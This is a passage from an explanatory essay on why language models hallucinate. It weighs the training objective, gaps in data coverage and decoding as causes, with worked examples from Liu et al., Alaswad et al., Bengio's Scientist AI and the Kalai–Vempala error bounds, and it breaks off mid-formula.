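# Do language models hallucinate because they are trained to predict text rather than to model the world?

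## The claim and what would test it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their answers are fluent but sometimes include falsehoods, such as a wrong birthday, a dissertation that nobody wrote, or a button that does not exist on the web page. Researchers call these errors hallucinations and disagree about their cause. Some blame the goal of training, because a model learns to predict text and nothing in that training checks the text against the world. Others blame facts that are rare in the training data, scoring that rewards guesses, or the way software uses the model's probabilities to choose each token.

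### Training and generation

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, divide training into four stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, much of it from the web. At each position in a passage the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The training software looks up the token that really came next and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, to make that token more probable. The score it tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss, which for text comes down to a short formula:

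L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

T is the number of positions, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Jurafsky and Martin use the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.44 ("all"), 0.33 ("the"), 0.15 ("your") and 0.08 ("that"). The loss at that position is then:

- if the text goes on with "all", −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82
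- if the text goes on with "that", −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53

The training loss has no term for truth, so a false sentence in the training text adds no more loss than a true one to which the model gives the same probability. Knowledge can still lower the loss, because a model that correctly completes "The square root of 4 is" predicts the text better than one that does not.

Instruction tuning applies the same loss to a smaller collection of instructions with suitable responses, but computes it only on the response tokens. In preference alignment, people or another model compare two responses to a prompt, and training raises the probability of the one they chose. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers these methods at book length; they often include a separate reward model trained on such comparisons. The chosen response need not be true. In one pair that Jurafsky and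 Martin adapt from a public dataset, the better-rated answer about ketchup includes the claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". In another pair, the rejected answer to a question about malaria is an admission of ignorance.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems in mathematics or logic, and a program checks the results and rewards correct attempts. Some of these checks cover only the form of a response, such as its length or whether it contains a keyword, so a false answer can pass.

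To answer a question, the software joins the user's words to the developer's standing instructions, splits the text into tokens and runs them through the network. It then picks one token from the resulting probabilities, a step called decoding, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The temperature setting changes the probabilities before the draw. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely.

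### What counts as a hallucination

Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would count the reply as a hallucination, because it contradicts the source. A researcher who studies general knowledge would not. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, start from this case and argue that every use of the word assumes a standard of truth, usually without stating it. Their definition has four parts:

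- a reference world W, made up of possible states, possible histories of interaction and rules for which combinations are admissible
- a view V, the part of W that the model can see for a given input x
- a conflict policy P, which settles which source wins when sources disagree
- a truth function T, which marks each claim c as true, false or unknown

An output hallucinates if and only if T returns "false" for at least one of the claims in it.

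In one of their examples, the question is who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model names Haruki Murakami and praises his novels about alienation and surrealism. W is the official record of the prizes. V is empty because the model has no document to read and relies on what its weights retain. P gives real-world facts priority over that memory. T marks the claim about the prize false, because Jon Fosse won it, and the claim about Murakami's themes true. One false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination.

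A benchmark that counts only false claims will miss unsupported claims that T marks "unknown". In another example, a retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital. The model still supplies a capital, which T marks false, and a population of two million, which T marks unknown. The population figure is unsupported because the model had no adequate evidence for it, but the reference world does not contradict it.

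Liu and colleagues explain their definition of hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that shows in the output, and they set aside errors that come from incentives to sound confident. Taken literally, that would make a faulty world model the cause of hallucination by definition. Their formal test is more useful because it depends only on the claims in the output and the reference world, which leaves the cause open.

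Liu and colleagues distinguish what a model represents internally from what it claims. A model with an excellent internal picture of the world can still hallucinate if it makes overconfident statements on partial information, and one with a poor picture can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it is uncertain. They imagine a web agent whose internal picture of a page lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, it can report that it is unsure how to finish. The task still fails, but the agent has made no false claim. What a model represents is therefore only weak evidence of how often it hallucinates, and a low hallucination rate does not prove that its world model is good. The same group's benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), applies the definition in artificial worlds where a program has access to every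 fact.

### Three ways to be cut off from the world

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* that hallucination is a feature of the text-prediction objective, which favours what is statistically plausible over what is factually grounded. They support this with a formal argument that text only partly reveals the states behind it. Their example is the sentence "He dropped the glass, and it shattered". Readers see only the words, while the latent state is at first an intact glass in a hand and then, after the action of dropping it, a broken glass on the floor. Environment dynamics are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and the action.

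A language model might be separated from these dynamics because its loss scores tokens and has no term for the state of the glass. If the model tracks whether the glass is broken, it does so because this helps it predict words, and training never checks its record against a real glass. On this reading, the remedy would be a loss that also scores states.

The training data may be the problem instead. Pretraining text records what other people did and what happened next, so a model trained only on it gets no data on the results of its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives an example of what can go wrong. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu, so the sentence is good evidence about the menu. When a model samples the same sentence, nobody has checked a menu, but the sentence still enters the context and makes later text that assumes cheeseburgers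 more probable. The paper calls this a self-delusion and argues that a model must treat its own actions as interventions, not observations. Standard pretraining doesn't teach this, because the model always predicts from the correct preceding text and never from its own earlier guesses, a method that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing.

Changing the loss would not fix the problems that come from training only on passive records. Alaswad and colleagues concede that a model built to predict states can also learn spurious correlations from such training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards partly addresses this by training the model on its own attempts and their results, but it usually scores only the result, not the states in between.

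A third possibility is that the model lacks access to the information it needs when it answers, which is a separate matter from how it was trained. In the Nobel Prize example the view is empty, but an agent (a language model that can call other programs) could run a search and read the result before answering. In Liu and colleagues' terms, this changes V but not the model's weights. They expect large gains where the reference world consists of individual facts in documents, and much smaller ones where it is the state of a running program or a changing environment. A model may still misread the right document when it is in view. If search removed an error completely, that would show that the missing document was sufficient to explain the error, but it would be little evidence about what a different training objective could have done.

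### More than what?

The claim that text prediction causes hallucination means that language models hallucinate more than they would with a different training objective. One test is to train two models on the same data, one to predict text and the other with a different objective, and compare how often they hallucinate. Only this experiment isolates the effect of the objective, but it is expensive because it requires training both models. Comparing a language model with a different kind of system is cheaper, but the results are much harder to interpret.

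Alaswad and colleagues invented a two-player number game called FLUX, had a language model turn its written rules into an exact simulator, and trained an agent by trial and error over 30,000 practice games. The agent then won about 79% of its games against three language models, which won about 11%; invalid moves by the language models account for most of the rest. But the language models had only the rules in a prompt and no practice. The two sides also differed in training data and architecture as well as in objective, and the score counted wins, not false claims. The result illustrates the value of practice in a simulator, but we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from next-token prediction. Alaswad and colleagues present it as a case study, not as a general verdict on language models.

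A system trained on dynamics can also make false predictions. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) examines models that generate the future of an environment from its past and a chosen action. Some of the predicted futures barely depend on the action, and others contain impossible events, such as the ball in the video game Pong teleporting back into play after a point. These failures are most frequent in states that the training data cover poorly. Alaswad and colleagues accept that an explicit state makes a system's outputs consistent with its internal record, whether or not the record is accurate. They claim the advantage is that the system can detect a conflict between its record and new observations and correct itself. The comparison should therefore measure the rate of false claims under matched conditions.

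### What each account predicts

The rival explanations lead to different predictions about such an experiment. On the coverage account, models hallucinate about facts and situations that are rare or missing in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues develop a version of this account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. On the decoding account, hallucinations come from the step that picks tokens. Its supporters disagree about the direction of the temperature effect. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that high temperatures raise the risk of unfactual text, while *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists low temperatures and greedy decoding among the causes.

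The table gives each account in its pure form. Each column changes one thing and holds the other two fixed.

| Account | New objective | New data | New decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | False claims fall when training also scores states | More text of the same kind helps little | Little effect |
| Coverage | Little effect where the data are thin | False claims fall for the facts and situations added | Little effect |
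| Decoding | Little effect while tokens come from the same sampling method | Little effect | False claims rise or fall at once, without retraining |

Some results would support more than one explanation. If a developer added written descriptions of states to the training text and kept the cross-entropy loss, the data would change, but the model would also be trained to predict tokens that describe the state. An improvement would therefore fit both the objective and the coverage accounts. Abstention could also confuse the results. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy. A new objective that rewarded abstention would reduce false claims even if it taught the model nothing about states. An experiment on the objective account therefore has to keep the treatment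 of abstention fixed, or at least report how often each model declined to answer.

Switching from plain sampling to greedy decoding prevents false answers only when the model already gives the true answer the highest probability. Suppose the textbook's four probabilities belonged to four answers to a factual question. If the answer at 0.44 were true, sampling would produce a false answer 56% of the time and greedy decoding never would. If the answer at 0.33 were true, greedy decoding would always be wrong, while sampling would be right a third of the time.

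The accounts are compatible. *Hallucinations in LLMs* concludes that hallucinations usually come from data, training and inference together rather than from a single mechanism. A small trial by Kalai and colleagues shows how these can combine in one answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A private person's birthday seldom appears in training text, but training had still left the model more likely to give a date than to decline. Random sampling plausibly explains why the date changed between attempts. Greedy decoding would have made the answer repeatable but no more likely to be right.

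## Theory: what learning to predict text requires a model to know

Alaswad and colleagues give the fullest statement of the objective account. They set the goal of a language model beside the goal of a world model. Training a language model means minimising the cross-entropy loss on text. A world model has to learn the environment dynamics instead:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the latent state, aₜ is the action and f returns the next state, such as the broken glass on the floor in their example. The argument runs from this difference to hallucination:

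1. Next-token training scores only the probabilities of tokens. Nothing in it forces a model's picture of the world to respect cause and effect.
2. Text is a lossy projection of latent states. A state produces text with some probability, P(xₜ | sₜ), and much of the state never reaches the page.
3. The mapping is many-to-many, so the text does not determine the state.
4. A model can therefore predict text well without recovering the states or the dynamics behind it.
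5. In a situation unlike its training data, such a model drifts towards text that is probable on average and may be false. Alaswad and colleagues call this "objective-induced hallucination".

They say that writers seldom record exact speeds, distances or forces and struggle to describe several things happening at once, and that readers learn of private perceptions only through reports. Text conveys causes, the order of events, intentions and social norms much better. The mapping between states of the world and sentences is many-to-many. "The glass broke" fits a tumbler on concrete as well as a wine glass on tiles, and either accident could also be described as "there were shards everywhere". Even with more text, a model may never be able to tell which state lay behind a sentence unless it also has some assumption about which states are likely.

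The comparison is incomplete, though, because cross-entropy is a loss that a computer can minimise, while the formula for f describes what a finished model should compute without specifying a loss. A loss on states requires data that records the states. A simulator's log does, but a library or a video archive does not, so a world model trained on those has to infer the state from observations, just as a language model does. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) studies this situation formally. The model receives only an observation xₜ = g(sₜ). It must recover everything about the state from the observations, and predicting one step ahead from its own encoding must give the same result as encoding the state that actually follows. If two states always produce the same observations, no loss can make a model meet the first condition. The lossy projection is therefore a problem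 with the data, and changing the objective would not fix it. The coverage account also explains much of the drift in unfamiliar situations.

Alaswad and colleagues concede that an explicit state protects against internal inconsistency but not against factual error. They think the term "hallucination", as used for language models, conflates the two. A robot that has wrongly recorded a broken glass as intact will make plans consistent with that record, such as drinking from the glass, until its camera detects the shards. *MEND* (2026) defines hallucination in such systems as a predicted next state that is nearly impossible under the true dynamics, such as an agent on the far side of a wall it cannot pass through. According to *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, the fault can lie in the encoder that turns observations into a state, the part that predicts the next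 state, or the decoder that turns the prediction back into an image.

Correction also depends on new observations, and a chatbot that answers a single question about someone's birthday gets none. A birthday has no dynamics to learn because it never changes, so a system with the wrong date could predict every transition perfectly. The argument is much stronger for falling glasses than for fixed facts like birthdays.

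### LeCun, Bender and Koller, and Bengio

Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs builds world models, has argued for years that AI needs a different kind of training. LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), whose abstract Benzon posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes agents built around a "configurable predictive world model". Fortune (2025) quotes LeCun as saying in a podcast, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that a model that predicts the state of the world after an action can be used for planning.

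A Chinese news article, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), reports LeCun's comparison of the amount of public text with the amount of visual data a child receives. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, or 60 to 90 terabytes at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve, at two megabytes a second, has carried about 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both to about 100 terabytes and concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. But a system could be much less intelligent than a human and still rarely say anything false, and the amount of visual data a child receives has no obvious bearing on how often the child is right.

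In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun objects to generative models on the grounds that predicting the next word is tractable but predicting the next video frame pixel by pixel is not, because most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable. A video generator has to fill every pixel, so it invents plausible details. A chatbot that has begun a sentence with "Her birthday is" is in much the same position, because some date has to follow. LeCun's alternative, an architecture called JEPA, learns an abstract representation of the video and predicts only that, so it can discard whatever it cannot predict. This removes the need to invent details, but it doesn't give the model access to the latent state, because JEPA learns its representation from the video and nobody checks that representation against the real scene.

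Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form, the strings of characters themselves, has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and the intent of the person who produced it. If they are right, no amount of text could teach a model meaning, but that alone would not explain why models make false claims. A pocket calculator has no grasp of anybody's intent, and its answers are nearly always true. A model without meaning in this sense might still produce true sentences, provided that the true ones were also the most probable.

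Yoshua Bengio's version deals most directly with truth. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI, which would separate what people write from what is true. If a blog post wrongly says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, an ordinary language model trains on the sentence as it stands. Scientist AI's dataset would instead contain a "communication act", a true record that this blog made this claim on this date. The claim itself would be a latent variable, which may be true or false. The design reserves plain factual statements for direct measurements, the output of computations, proofs, and hypotheses whose probability the model has to estimate.

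Training would then aim at the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement given the whole dataset and a prior (the probability assigned before seeing any data). Whenever the dataset contains "A wrote X", the candidate explanations must include "X is true". A single fact can then explain what thousands of sources wrote. Jon Fosse's winning the prize explains the news coverage, but the blog post needs another explanation, such as a joke or a mistake. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares a model trained this way to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

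Bengio and colleagues raise the objection that, outside mathematics and formal science, nearly all the data would consist of communication acts, so the model might never learn to use the factual form properly. They answer that the latent variables provide a training signal in every field, because the model must assign a probability to "X is true" whenever someone asserts X. This works only if true facts usually make the best explanations and if the distinction between the factual form and communication acts carries over to new subjects. They present both as assumptions that experiments still have to confirm. They also state requirements for the software that would convert raw text into this format, but give no algorithm for it.

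The design therefore shows that someone can write down a training objective that includes truth, but there is no hallucination rate to compare with a language model's. An experiment would also be hard to interpret, because the proposal changes the data format and the training target together and adds a layer that can withhold an answer. According to 80,000 Hours, the plan is to keep roughly the same texts and most of the same methods.

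### Why the best predictor of text has to infer the state

Defenders of next-token prediction reply with a piece of mathematics about the loss. Let p be the true probabilities of the next token and q the probabilities that a model gives. The model's expected loss is

H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. The model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only when its probabilities are exactly right.

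Suppose that the text depends on a latent state θ. The right probabilities are then

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) = Σ_θ P(xₜ₊₁ | θ, x₁, …, xₜ) · P(θ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The last factor is the posterior over states, given the text so far. *Shaking the foundations* states that predicting from the past in this way is optimal for log-loss, and is the same as Bayesian prediction when latent variables govern the sequence. Programmers never write out the sum, and nobody knows what θ should range over for all human writing. Programmers train the network on the left-hand side, and it has to find some computation that yields the same numbers as the sum.

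Suppose, for illustration, that a dropped glass breaks in 80% of stories, and that the next sentence mentions shards in half of those stories and in none of the others. After "He dropped the glass", the best probability for shards is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the story continues "He picked it up and drank", the glass must be intact, and the best probability falls to about zero. A model that ignored whether the glass was broken and stayed at 0.4 would incur a loss of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 each time it met such a story. Tracking the state of the glass therefore reduces the loss, even though no term in the loss refers to glasses.

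Zhu (2026) argues in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that next-token prediction was not designed to teach dynamics, but that the loss trains different skills depending on which word comes next. A model must predict the result of an action to complete "He dropped the glass, and it…", and infer an action from its result to complete "The glass is in pieces because he…".

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) extends this reasoning to writers. What people write depends on what they have seen, believe and want, so inferring these helps a model predict text. The paper claims this only in a narrow sense, for relations between a writer's observations, internal states and words, and adds that existing models still fall short of the ideal. It still partially answers Bender and Koller, because intent is another latent variable that leaves traces in text. Whether tracking those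 traces counts as learning meaning depends on how "meaning" is defined, but the answer does not affect how often a model makes false claims.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) provides experimental support from a setting where researchers can compute the ideal predictor exactly. It examines transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that predict tokens from interacting agents. As the networks got better at prediction, they came to represent each agent's belief state, a summary of everything seen so far that suffices to predict what comes next. When the researchers replaced the beliefs in a running network with beliefs from a different sequence, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to those appropriate for the other sequence, so the network was using the beliefs to make its predictions. Next-token training can therefore produce a belief state, though there is also a proof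 that it need not. In this artificial setting, the states that mattered affected the tokens, and one cannot assume the same of human writing.

### Where the reply stops

Some states leave no trace in text. If two states give every possible passage the same probability, then

P(θ₁ | text) / P(θ₂ | text) = P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)

and reading more never shifts the odds between them. Take a private person whose birthday nobody has ever written down. Ignoring leap years and the slight differences between seasons, a perfect predictor gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. No model could achieve a lower loss. Yet people who state a birthday in writing usually know it, so the text to predict is a confident date and seldom an admission of ignorance. If the software samples a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Perfect prediction and constant hallucination can go together.

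Adding states to the loss would help here only if the training data included the date, and in that case a language model could have learned the date too.

The objective is at fault when a model learns from authors who write falsehoods. Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer some question repeat a popular misconception and 30% give the true answer, and that the model has worked out the truth, perhaps from more careful sources. It still minimises its average loss on these answers by giving the misconception a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 0.61. Giving the true answer 0.99 would raise the loss to 3.23. Training therefore pushes the model towards the false answer however much it knows. Clues about the author can change the prediction, because a specialist's article is more likely to be correct than a chain email, and developers use this when they tune a model to write like a careful expert.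 But the model is then still imitating authors, only more reliable ones. Bengio and colleagues' distinction between a claim and its truth is aimed at this problem, and it is the best argument in these papers for changing the objective.

The mathematics also describes the lowest possible loss, which no real model reaches, because training data are finite and the search for good weights is imperfect. If a distinction between two states matters for one token in a million, and ignoring it raises the loss on that token by 0.5, then learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.0000005. Almost any other improvement would lower the loss more. A model may therefore be an excellent predictor overall and still not know the distinction that a particular user's question depends on. The objective and coverage accounts are hard to tell apart here, because the distinction rarely matters in the data and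 the loss gives rare cases little weight.

### A model that believes its own guesses

All of this concerns a model that predicts text written by others, but a chatbot also has to continue text it wrote itself. *Shaking the foundations* uses a small puzzle to show why the difference matters. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the box with the prize, with each box equally likely. An expert who knows θ always opens the right box. A model is trained on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records never include θ.

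As a passive predictor, the model does everything right. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

where a is the box that the expert opened. The model predicts a prize with certainty, and there is one. Nobody told it where the prize was. It inferred the latent state from the behaviour of someone who knew, just as the mathematics of the loss implies that it should.

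When the model picks the box itself, it has no access to θ, so it samples a box, say box 1. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, the same formula raises the probability that the prize is in box 1 to 1. If it had sampled box 2, the formula would have done the same for box 2. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, but half the time the box will contain a frog.

The mistake is to condition on the choice when the model should treat it as an intervention. Conditioning means learning that something happened and revising one's beliefs about its causes as well as its effects. Intervening means bringing the thing about oneself, which says nothing about its usual causes. A thermometer that reads 30 °C is evidence of a hot day, unless you have just held a lighter to it. Writing do(a) for an action that the model chose without knowing θ, the correct calculation is

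P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Opening the box will still reveal where the prize is. What the model can't do is learn this from having chosen the box.

A longer game in the paper shows how the error can persist. A gambling machine has five levers. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An unreliable expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that conditions on its own pulls treats them as the expert's, so each pull multiplies the odds that the lever is the best one, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out divides those odds by three, so a failed pull still doubles them. In one run of twenty rounds, such a model pulled the same wrong lever nineteen times and collected five rewards. It settled on a wrong lever in two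 of its three runs. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, a failed pull cut the odds to a third, and in all three runs it ended up mostly pulling the best lever.

The same confusion occurs in driving. A program trained on recordings of human drivers may learn to brake whenever the dashboard brake light is already lit. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) identifies the hidden cause as the hazard on the road, which made the driver brake and so lit the light.

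An invented birthday fits this pattern. In training text, a writer who gives a date has usually seen it somewhere, so the written date is strong evidence of the real one. In the trial by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July without looking it up, and the date then became part of its context. If the user next asked for Kalai's star sign, a model that conditions on its own words would confidently answer Cancer. A model that treated the date as its own intervention would learn nothing from it about Kalai's birthday, and would still consider all twelve signs about equally likely. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that is unsure who wrote a research paper, guesses "Maxwell" and then writes the rest of its answer as if that guess were correct.

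Self-delusion explains the star sign better than the date. The model made the first false claim because it lacked the fact and produced a date anyway. The theory explains why the model would become more confident after a guess and build further claims on it. It takes experiments to show how often this happens in practice and whether errors snowball through long answers.

### When the problem disappears

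Self-delusion requires a hidden state. If the model can see θ, its choice of box adds no information, so conditioning on that choice and intervening on it give the same prediction. Similarly, a chatbot with Kalai's date of birth in a document in its context doesn't need to infer the date from its own sentence. Even when the state is only partly visible, *Shaking the foundations* predicts little harm if the observations are informative enough to determine what the writer knew or intended. The danger is greatest when the context is ambiguous and the model cannot collect more information.

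For other cases the paper proposes a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model gives its probabilities for the next action and samples one, which stays in the history. An expert who knows θ then reveals what they would have done, and the loss is computed from the probability the model gave to the expert's action. The ordinary loss still applies to the user's words and other observations. In the birthday example, the model would write 3 July and a teacher would supply the real date. After many such corrections for many people, the model would stop treating its own earlier statement as evidence.

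The expert is the expensive part, because they have to respond to whatever the model does. Existing recordings cannot replace them. Once the model departs from what the expert did in a recording, that recording no longer shows what should come next. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a game with the prize in the other box. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem. *Shaking the foundations* left it open in 2021, and researchers are still working on it. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), for example, studies learners that imitate an expert without seeing everything the expert sees.

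In language, nobody can tell in advance which words the user will write and which the model will, so the model would have to learn an observed and a self-generated version of every token. For a history of three tokens with two possible values each, this raises the number of cases from 2³ = 8 to 4³ = 64.

Douglas and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require an expert, which is to train the model repeatedly on its own actions and their results. They prove that this eliminates self-delusion in the limit, for a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions and a reward that is either given or withheld at the end. Self-delusion also decreased in models they trained on simple games. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback already has some of this effect on chatbots. That seems plausible where the feedback depends on the facts. But if a rater doesn't know when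 Kalai was born and prefers confident answers to hesitant ones, the feedback won't train the model to treat its guess as uncertain.

Counterfactual teaching keeps the log-loss on actions, which for a language model are tokens, and adds no loss on θ. It improves the model by training it on histories that contain its own choices, together with a signal from someone who knows the answer. Self-delusion is therefore evidence against training a model only on passive records, but only weak evidence for training it to predict states instead of tokens. A world model that updated its explicit state whenever it made a guess would have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues, who want a different objective, still need a separate rule that treats the system's published predictions as interventions.

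### The version of the objective account that survives

Modelling the world helps a language model predict text whenever the state of the world affects what people write. Alaswad and colleagues would therefore be wrong if they meant that a language model has no reason to model the world, but their claim is mostly more modest. They accept that researchers have found representations of objects and spatial relations inside language models, but object that the training loss doesn't guarantee that these representations are accurate or that the model will update them correctly. That is correct, but the same limitation applies to world models trained on video.

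The objection that holds up is that the loss rewards predicting the text a writer would probably have produced. When writers are mistaken, the best prediction repeats their mistake, and neither a larger model nor more text of the same kind will change that. The objective account therefore predicts that a model asked about a popular misconception will sometimes represent the right answer internally but output the wrong one, which ignorance alone would not produce. In such a case, the fault would lie in how the model turns what it represents into text rather than in its model of the world, contrary to *HalluWorld*'s claim that hallucination is "fundamentally a world-modeling failure".

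A model cannot learn an unrecorded birthday, however, so even a loss that measured whether its answers were true could at best teach it to spread its probability over the year and decline to name a date.

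## Theory: error bounds for facts that are rare in the training data

An unrecorded birthday is an extreme case. More often, the fact appears in writing, but so rarely that a given training set may not include it. The coverage account attributes hallucinations to such gaps. A series of recent proofs gives the lowest rate of false claims that a model can reach on such facts if its output matches the statistics of real text.

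### Estimating what the data leave out

Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, sampled at random from everything written on the subject. Many concern Einstein and other celebrities, while some come from obituaries that a newspaper printed once. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the same source gives a birthday that the training set lacks. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once by the total number of statements, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

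The estimate works because a statement whose fact appears only once in the set would have been new to someone who had read all the others. The share of such statements is therefore used to estimate the missing mass. If 20 million of the 100 million birthdays appear once, the estimated missing mass is 20%. The model may remember the facts that appeared once, but the estimate concerns facts it has never seen.

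### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connect this estimate to hallucination. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at a place called Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. A model that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about people's lunches will produce mostly falsehoods. With probability at least 1 − δ,

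g(H) ≥ M − Mis − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

- g(H) is the hallucination rate, the probability that the model's output states a falsehood.
- M is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, the number of training documents.
- Mis is the miscalibration, roughly the amount of probability that would have to move between statements to make the model calibrated.
- e⁻ˢ is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones.
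- δ is the chance that the inequality fails.

The last term allows for sampling error in M and is about 0.0006 with δ = 0.01 and 100 million documents. The term before it is also tiny for lunches, because there are far more possible lunches than lunches people actually ate. If half of the lunches in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model will therefore invent about half of the lunches it describes.

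Here, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with any given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. Calibration therefore means agreement with how often people write something, and it applies to the content of a statement, however worded. It is a weak requirement, since even a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated.

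The proof uses the missing mass, which is the share of what people write that consists of facts the training set lacks. If the missing mass is 20%, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements that aren't in the training set. Nothing in its training distinguishes the true ones from the false, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

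Kalai and Vempala make these assumptions:

- The documents are independent samples from a source that never changes.
- Each document contains at most one fact, and none contains a falsehood.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. (A looser version lets them differ by a limited factor.)
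- The model writes without a prompt.

The assumptions of clean data and an unchanging world strengthen the result, because they make the model's task easier than it is in practice. The assumption about unseen statements matters most, because it excludes any fact that could be inferred from a rule.

The lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that, in the birthday example, would repeat a fact from its training data 80% of the time and otherwise pick an unseen statement at random. It would be useless as a language model, but it would be almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinate at most 20% of the time.

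### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to prompts and to models that can abstain. They compare writing statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. In their imaginary test, half of the items are valid statements, as frequent as in real text, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Then

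err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − c

where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, m is the share of test items that it misjudges and |V| is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap, c, is the difference between the share of the model's output that it would accept and the share of real text that it would accept.

The factor of two comes from comparing the test with the model's output for each kind of mistake:

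- If the model accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. But the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- If the model rejects valid statements that make up a share r of real text, they make up r/2 of the test. A calibrated model also devotes about r of its output to statements below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of this can be valid, because there are |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is wrong.

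If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a model might give each date a probability of 1/365 and never abstain. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the model rejects them all, including the right one, and misjudges half of the test. The calibration gap is zero because no date passes the threshold. The formula therefore gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

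For a whole training set, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − c

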